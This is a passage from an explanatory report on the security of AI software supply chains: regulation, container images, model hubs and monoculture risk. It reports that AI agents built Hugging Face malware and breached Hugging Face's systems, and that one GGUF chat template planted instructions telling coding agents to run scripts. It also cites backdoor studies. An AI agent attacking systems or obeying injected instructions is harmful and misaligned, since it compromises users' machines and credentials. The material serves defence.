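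Manufacturers' reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The reports go to a national security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the manufacturer must also tell affected users. These duties also cover products that were already on the market.

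Similar deadlines apply to severe security incidents, including those that put malicious code into a product.

The other main duties apply from 11 December 2027. A manufacturer must then:

- supply products without known exploitable vulnerabilities;
- keep an SBOM that covers at least the product's top-level dependencies;
- fix vulnerabilities without delay and normally provide security updates free of charge;
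- support the product for at least five years, unless people are likely to use it for less time;
- separate security updates from new features where this is technically feasible.

The first duty covers only flaws that an attacker could exploit in practice, so an image can meet it and still have scanner findings. A company would need to know which findings are exploitable, which should make well-founded VEX statements more valuable.

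Five years is much longer than the support periods common for AI software, but a manufacturer may fix only the newest version if users of older ones can move to it free of charge and without paying to change their hardware or software environment. This exception suits ordinary software with frequent releases better than it suits GPU images. If a new image needs a newer driver that doesn't support a customer's GPU, the customer may have to buy new hardware to get a security fix, and the exception wouldn't seem to apply.

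Open-source stewards have lighter duties than manufacturers. A steward is an organisation that provides sustained support for open-source software intended for commercial use, without being its manufacturer. vLLM belongs to the PyTorch Foundation, which seems to fit this definition. Stewards must have a written security policy, cooperate with authorities and report exploited flaws in software they help develop. They are exempt from the fines manufacturers can face, which go up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

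Hobbyists who publish free images without commercial activity are outside the Act, and the same should usually apply to a lab that publishes an image with a paper. Charging for the image, or offering it to make money from another service, could bring the publisher under the Act. Simply hosting other people's open-source software doesn't make a registry its manufacturer or distributor.

| Publisher | Reporting since September 2026 | Duties from December 2027 |
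|---|---|---|
| Company supplying an image commercially | yes | full manufacturer's duties |
| Open-source steward | appears to start in December 2027 | security policy, cooperation and some reporting |
| Hobbyist or lab without commercial activity | no | no |
| Company selling a product that contains a free image | yes, for its product | full duties, including for the free parts |

A company that puts a hobbyist's image into a product it sells in the EU must check the parts it includes and handle their flaws. If it finds a flaw in an open-source part, it must tell that part's maintainers and share any fix it has written. The hobbyist still has no obligation to provide an update.

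The Act leaves two gaps. A company that downloads an image for its own internal use isn't supplying a product, so the Act doesn't require it to replace a vulnerable container, although other cybersecurity laws may. The main duties also don't cover a product supplied before 11 December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies it afterwards, so an old, unmodified commercial image may be subject only to the reporting rules.

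### US procurement rules

The US has no equivalent general law for software suppliers, but the federal government has set security requirements as a customer. In 2022 the White House budget office told agencies, in memorandum M-22-18, to collect signed statements from software producers that they followed secure development practices. The requirement would have covered a company selling an AI image, but not open-source software that an agency downloaded for free.

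The budget office withdrew that memorandum in January 2026 and let each agency choose requirements according to risk, so a supplier may face different demands from different agencies. An agency can still ask for the statement or an SBOM in a contract, but neither document obliges anyone to fix a particular flaw by a particular date.

FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, has rules that affect images more directly. Its 2021 guidance on containers lets a provider deploy only images scanned within the previous 30 days. Its established monitoring rules give providers 30 days to fix high-risk findings, 90 for moderate ones and 180 for low ones, although FedRAMP has been revising its approach.

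A provider that learned of the vLLM flaw on 2 February and depended on Red Hat's 3.2 image would have had five days to deploy the fix before a 30-day limit expired. For the 3.3 line, the fixed image may have arrived almost four months after that limit. FedRAMP lets providers record that they are waiting for a supplier, which is realistic but leaves the flaw in place.

### Should servers update images automatically?

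Automatic updating would remove the slowest human steps, such as waiting for an administrator to read a security notice. A program checks the registry, downloads a new image and replaces the containers. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers, where applicable, to switch on automatic security updates by default and let users opt out or postpone them. But the Act's introductory text excludes components, and products for professional networks where users wouldn't expect automatic updates. These exclusions probably cover most AI server images.

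The poisoned releases of 2026 are the strongest argument against automatic updating, which would have delivered them within minutes. Updates can also break a working server. The notes for vLLM 0.22.1 include a fix for images in which one component looked for files from the wrong CUDA version and failed to load. An automatic system could install such a fault on every server at once unless it tested the image first.

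A short delay avoids much of this conflict. With a four-day wait, an automatic system would have accepted vLLM 0.14.1 on 28 January, five days before the flaw became public. A two-week wait would have left servers vulnerable until 7 February, after detailed attack instructions were available. The four-day wait worked because vLLM's maintainers released the fix before announcing the flaw, but if attackers learn of a flaw before a fix is released, each day of waiting adds risk.

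How long to wait before updating also depends on the server. A poisoned release harms anyone who installs it, even on a private machine, if the malware can reach the internet. A flaw in video decoding harms only people whose servers accept video from a possible attacker. An operator of a private text model can reasonably wait a week for most updates, while an operator of a public video service should test and install a fix like this one the same day.

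Delaying updates helps only if they are eventually installed. An administrator who turns off automatic updates after reading about LiteLLM and then forgets the server has replaced a risk lasting hours with one that grows every month. It is better for the program that proposes new digests to also run tests after the waiting period and replace the containers if the tests pass. Operators can keep the previous digest to return to if the new image fails.

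## How do images compare with other ways of shipping AI software?

Someone who wants to run a language model doesn't have to use an image. Suppose a company wants to give its staff an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. It has at least six options:

1. Source code with a lock file. The staff download vLLM's source code, compile it and install the packages in a lock file, which usually includes a fingerprint for each one.
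2. A package manager. They run one command, and Python's installer fetches vLLM and picks compatible versions of everything it needs.
3. A model hub and the company's own server. They already have a program that runs models, such as llama.cpp, and download only the model from a hub (a site for sharing models, such as Hugging Face).
4. A public prebuilt image, such as vLLM's official one.
5. A hardened image. A vendor strips down or locks down an image to give attackers less to work with, and keeps rebuilding it for customers.
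6. A hosted API. Another company runs the model, and the staff send it requests over the internet.

Every option except the hosted API needs model weights, which usually come from a hub, so a hub's security risks also affect people who use prebuilt images.

| Route | Who assembles the stack | What the user can check | Who patches | What one compromise reaches | Same result years later? | Who sees the data |
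|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code and lock file | the user | source code and package fingerprints | the user | users who add the bad version to their lock file | only if every package is still online and still compiles | the user |
| Package manager | the installer, on the user's machine | package names and versions | the user, by upgrading | everyone who installs the bad version | unlikely without a record of the versions | the user |
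| Model hub and own server | the user, except for the model | file format, fingerprints, any code beside the weights | the user, for the server; the model's publisher, for its files | everyone who downloads that model | yes for the weights, if the user keeps a copy | the user |
| Public image | the image's publisher | digest, signature, contents | the publisher rebuilds, the user replaces | everyone who runs the image or builds on it | yes, if the user keeps the image and a GPU that suits it | the user |
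| Hardened image | the vendor | digest, signature, contents, and often an SBOM and build record | the vendor rebuilds, the user replaces | the vendor's customers for that image | yes, on the same conditions | the user |
| Hosted API | the provider | the answers and the contract | the provider | potentially every customer's prompts | only while the provider keeps the model | the user and the provider |

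### What decides between them

For a hospital or a law firm, the last column may be the deciding factor. An API provider normally has to process a prompt in readable form to answer it, so the customer depends on the provider's contract and security. With the other routes, prompts stay on machines the user controls, as long as nothing in the stack is malicious.

The API provider also takes over nearly all the patching. When vLLM's video flaw became public, a provider running vLLM could update its own servers without its customers having to install anything, but the customers had no way to check that the servers had been updated.

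API customers still run some software. Many people who installed LiteLLM in March may never have run a model themselves, but the malicious packages took SSH keys, database passwords and Kubernetes settings as well as API keys, according to Traefik's *LiteLLM and why agent governance must live outside the runtime*.

They could take so much because a Python package normally runs with all the rights of the account that installs it, which on a developer's laptop may cover every file the developer owns. A container with careful start-up options can reach only the folders and credentials the user gives it, so the same malware would find less there. This is an advantage of images, although someone who prefers packages can install them inside their own container.

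A lock file written before the March attack would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM versions, but it doesn't cover the operating system or the GPU driver. Building from source lets users read all the code except closed libraries such as NVIDIA's, but few companies have the staff to read vLLM and all its dependencies. In practice, companies that build from source trust the same authors as image users do, but assemble more of the software themselves.

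Images do best on reproducibility. A saved image still contains the same files years later, whereas none of the old builds that Malka and colleagues repeated produced the original digest. However, an old image's CUDA libraries may not support newer GPUs. A hosted API is the worst choice for anyone who needs to repeat a result, because the provider can retire the model or change how it runs.

### Is it safer to download only the weights?

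Someone who downloads only a model's weights and loads them with a trusted server avoids a stranger's operating system files, Python packages and start-up settings. Weights are numbers, which can't run commands, but whether the download contains only numbers depends on the file format and on what else the server reads from the repository.

Safetensors is the safest common format. It holds the weights and a short description of them, and its loader rejects any file with extra data at the end. Older formats, custom model code and chat templates all give an attacker more opportunities.

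### Pickle files

PyTorch users have traditionally saved models with pickle, Python's built-in way of writing objects to a file. A pickle file is a list of steps for rebuilding those objects, and a step can call almost any function. An attacker can add a step that runs a system command when someone loads the file.

Attackers have used this on Hugging Face for some time. ReversingLabs reported such malware in February 2025. According to heise online's *Hugging Face*, the models opened a reverse shell, which is a connection from the victim's computer that gives the attacker a command line on it.

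*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a March case in which the supposed model was a 10.2 KB file. Real Qwen2 weights take up at least hundreds of megabytes, so the size alone showed that the file was fake. It had been online for three days, and Hugging Face's scanners had either reported no issue or not yet finished. In May, *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) described another repository whose files collected environment variables and contacted outside servers when loaded. Hugging Face had flagged it as unsafe, but anyone could still download it.

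PyTorch reduced the danger in version 2.6, whose loader by default accepts only plain data and a short list of approved functions from a pickle file. Older versions are still exposed, as are programs that switch this protection off.

### Code that a model needs in order to load

The Transformers library has built-in code for only some model designs. Researchers who invent a new design put Python code for it in the repository beside the weights. A user who sets the option `trust_remote_code` lets Transformers download that code and run it with the user's permissions.

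In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) searched five hubs for custom code that runs when a model loads. They found it in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories (1.74%). This supports the case for shipping weights alone, since most models load without such code. But the figure doesn't count pickle files, and the exceptions include well-known models. The study gives DeepSeek-R1 as an example, so careful users may have good reason to allow custom code.

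The researchers ran several code checkers on the files that could run during loading. Bandit flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but most of its findings were a careless way of checking for errors. A search for malware signatures mostly matched the markers of a 3D-graphics format. These results mainly show untidy code and give little evidence of how many repositories are hostile.

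Of the five hubs in the study, only Hugging Face automatically scanned every upload as of October 2025, and none fully isolated custom code while it ran. Siddiq and colleagues also ran several malware scanners used for Hugging Face uploads on the repositories they had collected. The scanners flagged nothing in the code that runs during loading, but they mainly inspect model files and aren't designed to check accompanying Python scripts.

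In the forum posts and bug reports that the researchers read, many developers mistakenly thought the option only allowed the library to read a model's description.

In November 2026 JFrog found an attacker using this route. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the case:

1. On 24 November a new account published a fake model called `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`. Its configuration file directed Transformers to the attacker's Python code, and two pickle files held the same malware.
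2. Anyone who loaded the model with `trust_remote_code` would run the malware before the library read any weights.
3. The malware collected environment variables, including those of the container's first process, and any Kubernetes credentials it could find.
4. It uploaded what it found to the attacker's own repository on Hugging Face.

JFrog concluded that an AI agent had built and uploaded the model. The malware first ran 14 seconds after the upload, when the agent tested it on its own machine and so published its own API key and database password. Five hours later the account uploaded a second model, which had no weights, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

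A company may block a model server's internet access except to Hugging Face, which the server needs for weights. That would stop most malware of this kind, but it didn't prevent this theft because the malware uploaded the stolen data to Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup recommends letting such servers download from Hugging Face but blocking uploads. Downloading the weights in advance and running the server without internet access would also have stopped the theft.

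### Instructions in a chat template

Chat templates, which format a conversation for the model, can contain simple logic, such as a rule that adds a sentence if the user's message contains a certain word. *BadTemplate* (2026) points out that whoever controls the template can add hidden text to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message.

Templates matter most in GGUF, the usual format for running models on personal computers. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* attributes the format's popularity to keeping everything needed to run a model in one file and to quantization, which can shrink the weights by 50–75%. The template is text in that same file. According to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026), programs load it automatically, and an attacker can change it with ordinary editing tools and no further training.

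Most programs that load GGUF files restrict what a template can do, so the template can't run system commands itself. An attacker can still use the template to influence the model, and through the model the user or an AI agent.

Düzgün (2026) reports in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that two accounts did this in November 2026. He scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November and found five malicious GGUF models.

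The account Mir2k uploaded two model files, each with a Windows program attached after the end of the weights, where model software never reads. The files' templates were clean at first. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that four days later the account replaced them with templates that made the model begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, Windows' command language. A user who pasted the line into PowerShell would extract and start the hidden program. It could steal passwords and record the screen, and it mined cryptocurrency when the computer was idle.

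The other account, timdedid, targeted coding agents. If the user's message contained "What is", the template added a false instruction telling the agent to download and run a script. The attack could work only if the user had allowed the agent to run commands.

Loading any of the five files did nothing harmful by itself, so the title's "2400+ victims" is too strong. Düzgün partly concedes this when he notes that Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people. Copies of the Mir2k models downloaded before 26 November also lacked the template that triggered the attack. A user who had pinned the earlier revision would have kept the clean template, but the file would still have contained the hidden program.

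The scan looked for hostile templates and hidden data in GGUF files, so five in 3.27 million isn't the rate of malicious models on Hugging Face. The scan wouldn't have counted a pickle attack or the model that JFrog found two days earlier. Düzgün wrote the detection tool that his post recommends, and nobody seems to have repeated the scan.

### A fake release from OpenAI

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes the year's most visible incident, which used none of these tricks. The repository copied OpenAI's Privacy Filter model almost word for word and added one instruction telling users to run a script.

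The script printed fake training messages so that it appeared to be working. Meanwhile, a function that supposedly verified a checksum fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it. On Windows, the command installed a program that stole browser passwords, login tokens and cryptocurrency wallets. The attacker could change the command at any time without touching the repository, so pinning a revision would not have helped.

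The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the attacker almost certainly inflated the repository's numbers. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two auto-generated patterns.

| Case, 2026 | Where the hostile content was | What the victim had to do | Downloads recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Qwen2 model, March | pickle file | load it without PyTorch's protection | 108 |
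| Fake OpenAI release, May | scripts beside the model | run a script on Windows | about 244,000, almost certainly inflated |
| JFrog's case, November | Python code and pickle files | load it with `trust_remote_code` or an unprotected pickle loader | no known victim |
| Mir2k, November | GGUF template and hidden program | paste a command the model printed | 1,946 |
| timdedid, November | GGUF template | give an AI agent permission to run commands | 482 |

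### How far the claim holds

Downloading only a model's weights is safer than downloading a whole image if the weights are in safetensors format, the server already supports the model's architecture, and someone has checked the template. An attacker then can't run code directly on the user's machine unless the server has a flaw.

A model can behave harmfully even if its file contains no hidden code. *Mind the Gap* demonstrates an attack on models that people convert to GGUF. Conversion rounds the model's weights, and the attacker trains the model so that harmful behaviour appears only after the rounding. The attack worked on three popular models. Neither testing the original model nor searching for hidden code would reveal the problem.

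Users who download only the weights also need a server, which may come as a package or an image and carry the same risks as any other software shipped that way. An image provides more of what users need, so comparing it with weights alone makes it look slightly worse than it is. Most users are better off keeping the weights and the server separate, with the weights in a safe format and the server in a container that can't reach the internet.

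The hub is a shared point of failure. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's internal systems, and OpenAI later reported that the agents were probably its own. They got in through a malicious dataset, using custom loading code and a template in the dataset's configuration, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*. Hugging Face said it had checked its container images and published packages and found them clean. It also reported no evidence of tampering with public models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). If the attackers had changed popular models, users who had pinned a revision and had a fingerprint from before the attack could have noticed.

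### Containers that come with research papers

Many conferences and journals invite authors to submit an artifact, meaning the code, data and software environment behind a paper, which reviewers then try to run. An image is a convenient way to supply the environment because reviewers don't have to find old packages themselves.

Universities rarely allow Docker on clusters that hundreds of people may share. Docker's background service normally runs as root, and anyone who can give it commands can start a container with access to the whole machine. Many clusters instead use Apptainer (formerly Singularity), which stores an image as a single file and runs the container under the researcher's own account. A hostile program inside therefore has no more access to colleagues' files than the researcher does.

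This arrangement protects the cluster better than the researcher. Apptainer normally shares the researcher's home folder with the container, and that folder may contain login keys and unpublished data. The option `--containall` gives the container an empty home folder instead, which is sensible for an image that came with a stranger's paper.

Apptainer can also run Docker images, but it first converts them by merging their layers into one file with a new fingerprint. The Docker digest and signature don't match that file, so a researcher should check them before the conversion and record the new fingerprint afterwards. The single file is easy to deposit in a long-term archive, which is safer than relying on a registry account that may lapse.

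The best-known security study of such images, *An analysis of security vulnerabilities in container images for scientific data analysis*, dates from 2021. Kaur and colleagues ran four scanners on container images for neuroscience and found hundreds of known vulnerabilities in them. Updating the software removed about two-thirds of the findings, and removing unused packages also helped.

Since then, some research platforms have started building images themselves. *Biomedical systems biology workflow orchestration and execution with PoSyMed* (Süwer, Chervontseva and colleagues, 2026) describes one for biomedical analysis. Researchers contribute the code for a tool, and the platform builds the image from a linked repository and scans it for vulnerabilities and malware. Only images built this way can run. Each runs in an isolated container, and the platform records the inputs and settings of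 every run.

PoSyMed's build and checking system prevents contributors from uploading a finished image with something hidden in it, and it lets later readers find out exactly what ran. Süwer and colleagues, who developed PoSyMed, compared 12 platforms and found that only theirs has its own such system. A scan can still miss hostile code in a contributor's repository, and PoSyMed's evaluation focuses more on its usefulness to researchers than on its resistance to attack.

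### Freezing the environment or patching it

PoSyMed makes each published version of a tool and its image permanent. This helps science because a result stays tied to the software that produced it, but the image also keeps any flaw found after publication.

The conflict is real because software changes alone removed two-thirds of the findings in the 2021 study. An updated numerical library may round differently, and a new version of PyTorch may choose a different method for the same calculation. These changes are often too small to matter, but a researcher can't know that without rerunning the analysis.

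The risk of a frozen image depends on how people use it. A reviewer who runs one offline, on the paper's own data and on a machine with no valuable credentials, takes little risk even if a scanner lists 800 flaws. Putting the same image behind a public website would be reckless. Feeding it data from strangers carries a risk between these two, because a malicious file can exploit a flaw in an old library that reads it, such as the video flaw in FFmpeg.

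Authors can reduce the conflict by keeping the original image archived and publishing a patched one for new work, along with the patched image's results on the paper's test cases. If these match the original results, most readers will never need the old image, but if they differ, the authors have learned that the finding depends on a software version.

### What companies pay for

A company that serves customers needs a working server, quick fixes and someone to hold responsible, and commercial publishers sell these in several forms. Such a company seldom needs the exact software from three years ago.

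Marketplace images come with an identified seller, a bill and a contract. The cloud provider's checks on sellers filter out crude malware and unsupported systems, but the buyer still has to judge whether the seller will keep the image up to date.

A company can keep approved images in a private registry. Staff copy an image from the public registry, check and scan it, and let the company's servers download only the copy. If an attacker moves a public tag, nothing changes inside the company until someone copies the new image. LiteLLM customers who used LiteLLM's private registry avoided the October malware. But the company has to keep its copies up to date and secure the registry. Many owners fail to secure theirs, judging by the thousands of open registries that Oliveira and Fiser found.

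"Hardened" describes two rather different kinds of product. The Center for Internet Security's images keep an ordinary operating system but change its settings, for example by switching off unneeded services. Docker's and Chainguard's hardened images mainly leave out software. Both companies say they build their images from source and keep the number of known vulnerabilities close to zero. Chainguard says it rebuilds its images daily, and Docker has advertised that its images reduce attack surface by up to 95%. That figure is hard to test because "attack surface" has no standard unit.

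Zhang and colleagues removed most reported vulnerabilities by deleting unused files, which is independent support for the principle behind hardened images. They didn't test any vendor's hardened image, though, and there doesn't seem to be a published independent test of hardened images for serving AI models.

vLLM's video flaw gives a rough idea of what such an image could do. The published attack ended with a system command, which needs a shell, the program that interprets commands. Many stripped images have none, so this version of the attack would probably have failed. But vLLM can't run without Python, and an attacker who manages to run Python code can do most of what a shell allows.

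NVIDIA's closed GPU libraries limit hardening further. A hardened AI image may therefore have a very clean operating system but still contain a large amount of software that the image's vendor can't inspect or repair.

Stripped images are also harder to extend. vLLM's two-line recipe for adding audio support would fail on an image with no shell, because Docker normally runs the second line in one. Vendors usually offer a fuller version for multi-stage builds.

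A low vulnerability count on a vendor's page is weak evidence by itself, because it depends on the scanner, the findings the vendor has hidden, and whether the image still has its package records. A fair test would compare hardened and ordinary images with the same version of vLLM, using several scanners and showing the hidden findings. It would also run working attacks against both and repeat the scans for a year to measure how quickly fixes arrive. Until someone publishes such a test, a buyer can run several scanners on a trial copy and ask the vendor to justify each finding it dismisses.

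## Do shared images reduce risk or concentrate it?

A hardened image may be safer for each customer than anything the customer would have built, but every customer then depends on the same vendor. A shared image can therefore lower the number of users that attackers compromise on average over many years, while raising the chance that they compromise a very large number at once. Arguments about whether shared images are good or bad often mix up these two quantities.

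### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from any measurement.

Suppose 1,000 companies need the same AI server. If each builds its own, each has an independent 2% chance of being compromised in a given year. If they all run one shared image, there is a 0.5% chance that an attacker poisons it and compromises all 1,000.

The average number of companies compromised per year is 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 with self-building and 1,000 × 0.005 = 5 with the shared image, so the shared image is four times better on this measure.

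The standard deviation measures how much the number of victims varies from year to year. For the self-builders it is √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4. Nearly every year has between 10 and 30 victims, and the chance of more than 50 is below one in ten million. For the shared image it is 1,000 × √(0.005 × 0.995), or about 70.5, because on average 199 years out of 200 have no victims and the other year has 1,000.

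If each victim loses the same amount no matter how many others are hit, the shared image is better because its expected number of victims is lower. But a mass failure may do more harm than the same number of separate ones. The victims all need outside specialists in the same week, and if they include most of a region's hospitals, patients have nowhere else to go. Suppose harm grows with the square of the number of victims, so that doubling the victims quadruples the harm. On that scale, the average harm is about 420 for self-building and 5,000 for the shared image, so self-building is better. The two are equal if harm grows with roughly the 1.36 power of the number of victims.

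A single company has little reason to think about any of this, because its own risk is 0.5% with the shared image and 2% without. It should choose the image, and so should the other 999. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which examines British financial firms' reliance on a few AI providers, describes the same effect, in which choices that are reasonable for each firm add up to a collective weakness.

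### When self-builders install the same package

Companies that build their own servers don't face independent risks, because most of them install the same popular packages. The example was therefore too favorable to self-building. Suppose each company has a 1.5% risk of its own, and there is also a 1% chance that an attacker poisons a common package and hits half of the companies at once. The expected number of victims is still about 20, with 15 from the individual risks and 5 from the shared package.

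| Illustrative result for 1,000 companies | Self-building, independent risks | Self-building, common package | Shared image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected victims per year | 20 | about 20 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 4.4 | 49 | 70.5 |
| Chance of 500 or more victims | practically zero | 1% | 0.5% |
| Victims in the bad year | rarely above 35 | about 508 | 1,000 |
| Average harm if it grows with the square | 420 | about 2,800 | 5,000 |

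The standard deviation rises elevenfold even though most of each company's risk is still its own. For *n* companies that each have the same risk *p*, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is *np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ], where ρ is the correlation between any two companies. ρ is 0 for independent companies and 1 for users of one shared image. The common package raises ρ only to about 0.12, but with 1,000 companies the formula multiplies that by 999, which makes the variance about 120 times as large.

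Self-building now has its own mass failure, which happens twice as often as the shared image's and hits about half as many companies. Only the shared image can hit every company at once. But on the squared measure it is now less than twice as bad as self-building, down from twelve times as bad, and it still has a quarter as many expected victims as self-building.

The 0.5% figure assumes that the publisher of the shared image is considerably more careful than its users. The publisher installs packages too, and if it were as likely as the average company to install the poisoned one, that alone would give it a 0.5% risk, before counting stolen passwords. If its total risk were 2%, like everyone else's, the expected number of victims would be 20 with or without sharing, and sharing would only add the chance of every user being compromised at once. An attacker also gains far more by compromising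 the publisher than by compromising one user, so the publisher has to withstand more determined attacks.

### How much do self-builders really share?

The overlap is large where it has been measured. In *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain*, Hu, Nie and colleagues (2025) mapped the dependencies among 13,486 Python and JavaScript packages related to language models. Most dependency trees were tiny, but a few large ones held 77.66% of the packages. The five most connected packages had an average of 1,207 dependents, and a flaw in Transformers could reach more than 1,300 packages directly or indirectly.

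These figures count packages and don't measure how many people install each one. They are also an upper limit on how many packages a flaw could affect, since a package may depend on Transformers and never call the flawed part. Still, most self-built environments for language models include Transformers, so a poisoned release would probably affect many self-builders at once.

Python packages in general show similar concentration. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026) simulated how changes in maintenance spread through PyPI and attributed about 80% of the total effect to 0.10% of the packages. *Hidden Amplifiers* (2026) cites an earlier finding that a single maintainer's account on npm, the JavaScript package registry, can affect up to a million packages, so an attacker may need only one person's login to reach a great many users.

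The March attack on LiteLLM is a real example. Daniel Hnyk counted 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them didn't restrict the version in a way that would have kept out the malicious releases (Willison, 2026, *LiteLLM Hack*). FutureSearch points out that a library's author may not notice this problem, because a lock file protects the author's own builds, while someone who installs the library fresh gets the newest LiteLLM that it allows. Hnyk's count leaves out packages that depend on LiteLLM only through another package. It also gives unused packages the same weight as popular ones, so the share of users affected could be much smaller or larger than 88%.

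Research on companies is less informative about shared software. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) collected business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents and found that the best-connected 10% of companies held about 80% of those relationships. The study concludes that concentration is rising, but the evidence is mixed. Two of its measures rose over time, but so did a third that increases when relationships are spread more evenly. The search also started from 36 model providers, so those companies are bound to look central.

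Its finding that hardware and computing power formed the most concentrated part of the network does matter for images. NVIDIA was linked to 165 organisations outside its own cluster, and AMD to 48. Companies that build their own images for NVIDIA's GPUs all copy the same closed CUDA libraries, even if they choose everything else carefully.

### How many users does a poisoned release reach?

A poisoned image compromises every user only if all of them download it before somebody removes it. The number of victims is roughly the number of users, times the share who accept new versions instead of pinning one, times the chance that such a user downloads the image before its removal.

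Suppose each of the 1,000 companies downloads the shared image once a month, at a random time. If the image contained malware for four hours, about six companies would download the infected version. Over three days, about 100 would, and over a month, all of them would. But if every company ran a program that fetched the newest image each hour, all 1,000 would download the malware within the four hours. Removing malware quickly therefore protects companies that update at different times, but frequent automatic updating takes away that protection. The same arithmetic applies to the common package used by companies that build their own images.

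According to PyPI (2026), the malicious LiteLLM releases in the March attack were first reported 1 hour and 19 minutes after upload and quarantined 2 hours and 32 minutes after upload. These times support the longer estimates of the exposure window over LiteLLM's own figure of 40 minutes. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads and Hnyk counted 46,996 in 46 minutes, though neither counted individual people. Both counts work out to roughly 800 to 1,000 downloads a minute, so most of the difference comes from the length of time each one covers.

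About half of that window passed before anyone reported a problem, and then 13 reports arrived. Popular software has an advantage because one alert user can warn everyone else. If an attacker compromises only one company, that company may have nobody to warn it, as METR found when a thief used its model credits for three weeks.

The harm to each victim depends on what the poisoned program could reach, so a poisoned gateway does more harm than a poisoned inference server with no tokens or internet access. A shared image may make a careful setup more common if its publisher documents one, or it may spread a careless start-up command to all its users.

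Recovery is easier to organise from one place. After the attack on KICS, Docker disabled the malicious digests for everyone and notified the affected users. PyPI could withdraw LiteLLM's bad versions too, but it couldn't see the private images that companies had built with them, so each company had to search its own. Central recovery has limits, however, because a mass attack forces all its victims to replace their credentials at the same time.

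An accidental flaw differs from malware because everyone already running the image has it. Their risk grows after the flaw becomes public and lasts until they update. The publisher can release one fix for all of them, but the fix may take much longer to arrive through a second publisher, as vLLM's video flaw showed.

### The argument against software monocultures

The best-known case against everyone running the same software is older than containers. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, wrote about Microsoft Windows, which then made up about 94% of the consumer operating systems sold in the US. Their argument runs as follows:

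1. A computer attack threatens a whole society only if it hits something unique and indispensable, such as an air traffic system, or if it spreads from machine to machine without stopping.
2. Society can protect unique targets by concentrating money and experts on them.
3. It can't do the same for millions of ordinary computers, whose owners mostly aren't experts.
4. An attack spreads easily among identical computers, because it doesn't have to guess what it will find on the next one.
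5. Spare computers don't help if they have the same flaw. Only different kinds of computer limit the damage.

Every copy of vLLM's popular official image had the same video-handling flaw, so running ten copies behind one website would not have made the site any safer.

A poisoned image fits the argument less well. It usually spreads from the publisher to the users, and the spread slows or stops once the publisher removes it. The publisher's release system more closely resembles the unique target in the first two steps, which Geer and colleagues thought society could defend. But an open-source project may have a few engineers, an unrevoked key and nobody awake when the malware is released. Attacks can also cascade from one publisher to the next, as when the theft at Trivy led to the one at LiteLLM.

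Critics made several objections, and some of them hold up better for images than others.

Maintaining a variety of images costs money. In his exchange with Geer in *Monoculture* (2003), Dave Aucsmith compared a company's computers to an airline's fleet. Airlines standardise their aircraft to save on maintenance, rather than buying as many types as possible in case one has a design defect. The comparison has some force for AI servers, because each extra image needs its own testing on expensive GPUs. But it leaves out attackers, who look for the defect that would affect the most computers.

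**Computers running the same software can still differ in how vulnerable they are.** Bruce Schneier, who helped write the 2003 report, later found three flaws in its argument. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he pointed out that the Storm worm infected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because the others had different firewalls, antivirus programs and settings. Two companies using the same vLLM image may also differ in whether the server is online, whether it accepts video and which keys it holds. These differences protect many users from an attack on a flaw, but they protect them less from a poisoned image, which is already running inside the firewall.

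How much a little diversity helps depends on the attack. Schneier also argued that two systems are barely better than one, whereas hundreds of varieties protect potatoes in South America. *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture* (Fisher, 2004) reports that Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, went further in a 2004 debate with Geer. Charney noted that the Slammer worm infected a tiny fraction of 1% of the internet's computers and still slowed the network, and he argued that diversity would therefore have to mean millions of operating systems. His argument is a good one for worms that clog a network, but the harm from credential theft grows with the number of victims, and halving that number removes at least half the harm.

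**Computers running the same image can be made to differ automatically.** In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) considered the comparison between computer and biological monocultures misleading and recommended combining a monoculture with automated diversity. The standard example of such diversity is randomizing memory addresses. The attack on vLLM's video flaw got around this using information leaked in an error message. Randomization also doesn't stop malware shipped in the image, because that code doesn't need to guess addresses.

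Geer returned to the question in 2007 with a more balanced position in *The Evolution of Security*, published in ACM Queue. He wrote that identical computers are easier to manage, but that no single attack can hit every computer in a diverse set. He gave the example of honeybees, whose queens mate with about 12 males and so produce genetically diverse workers. In an experiment, diverse colonies caught a disease as often as uniform ones, but more of their workers survived and the losses varied less.

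He also cited simulations in which the risk of a general collapse jumped once about 40% of computers were alike. That threshold applies to attacks that spread from victim to victim, whereas the number of victims of a poisoned image rises with the image's share of users, with no obvious jump.

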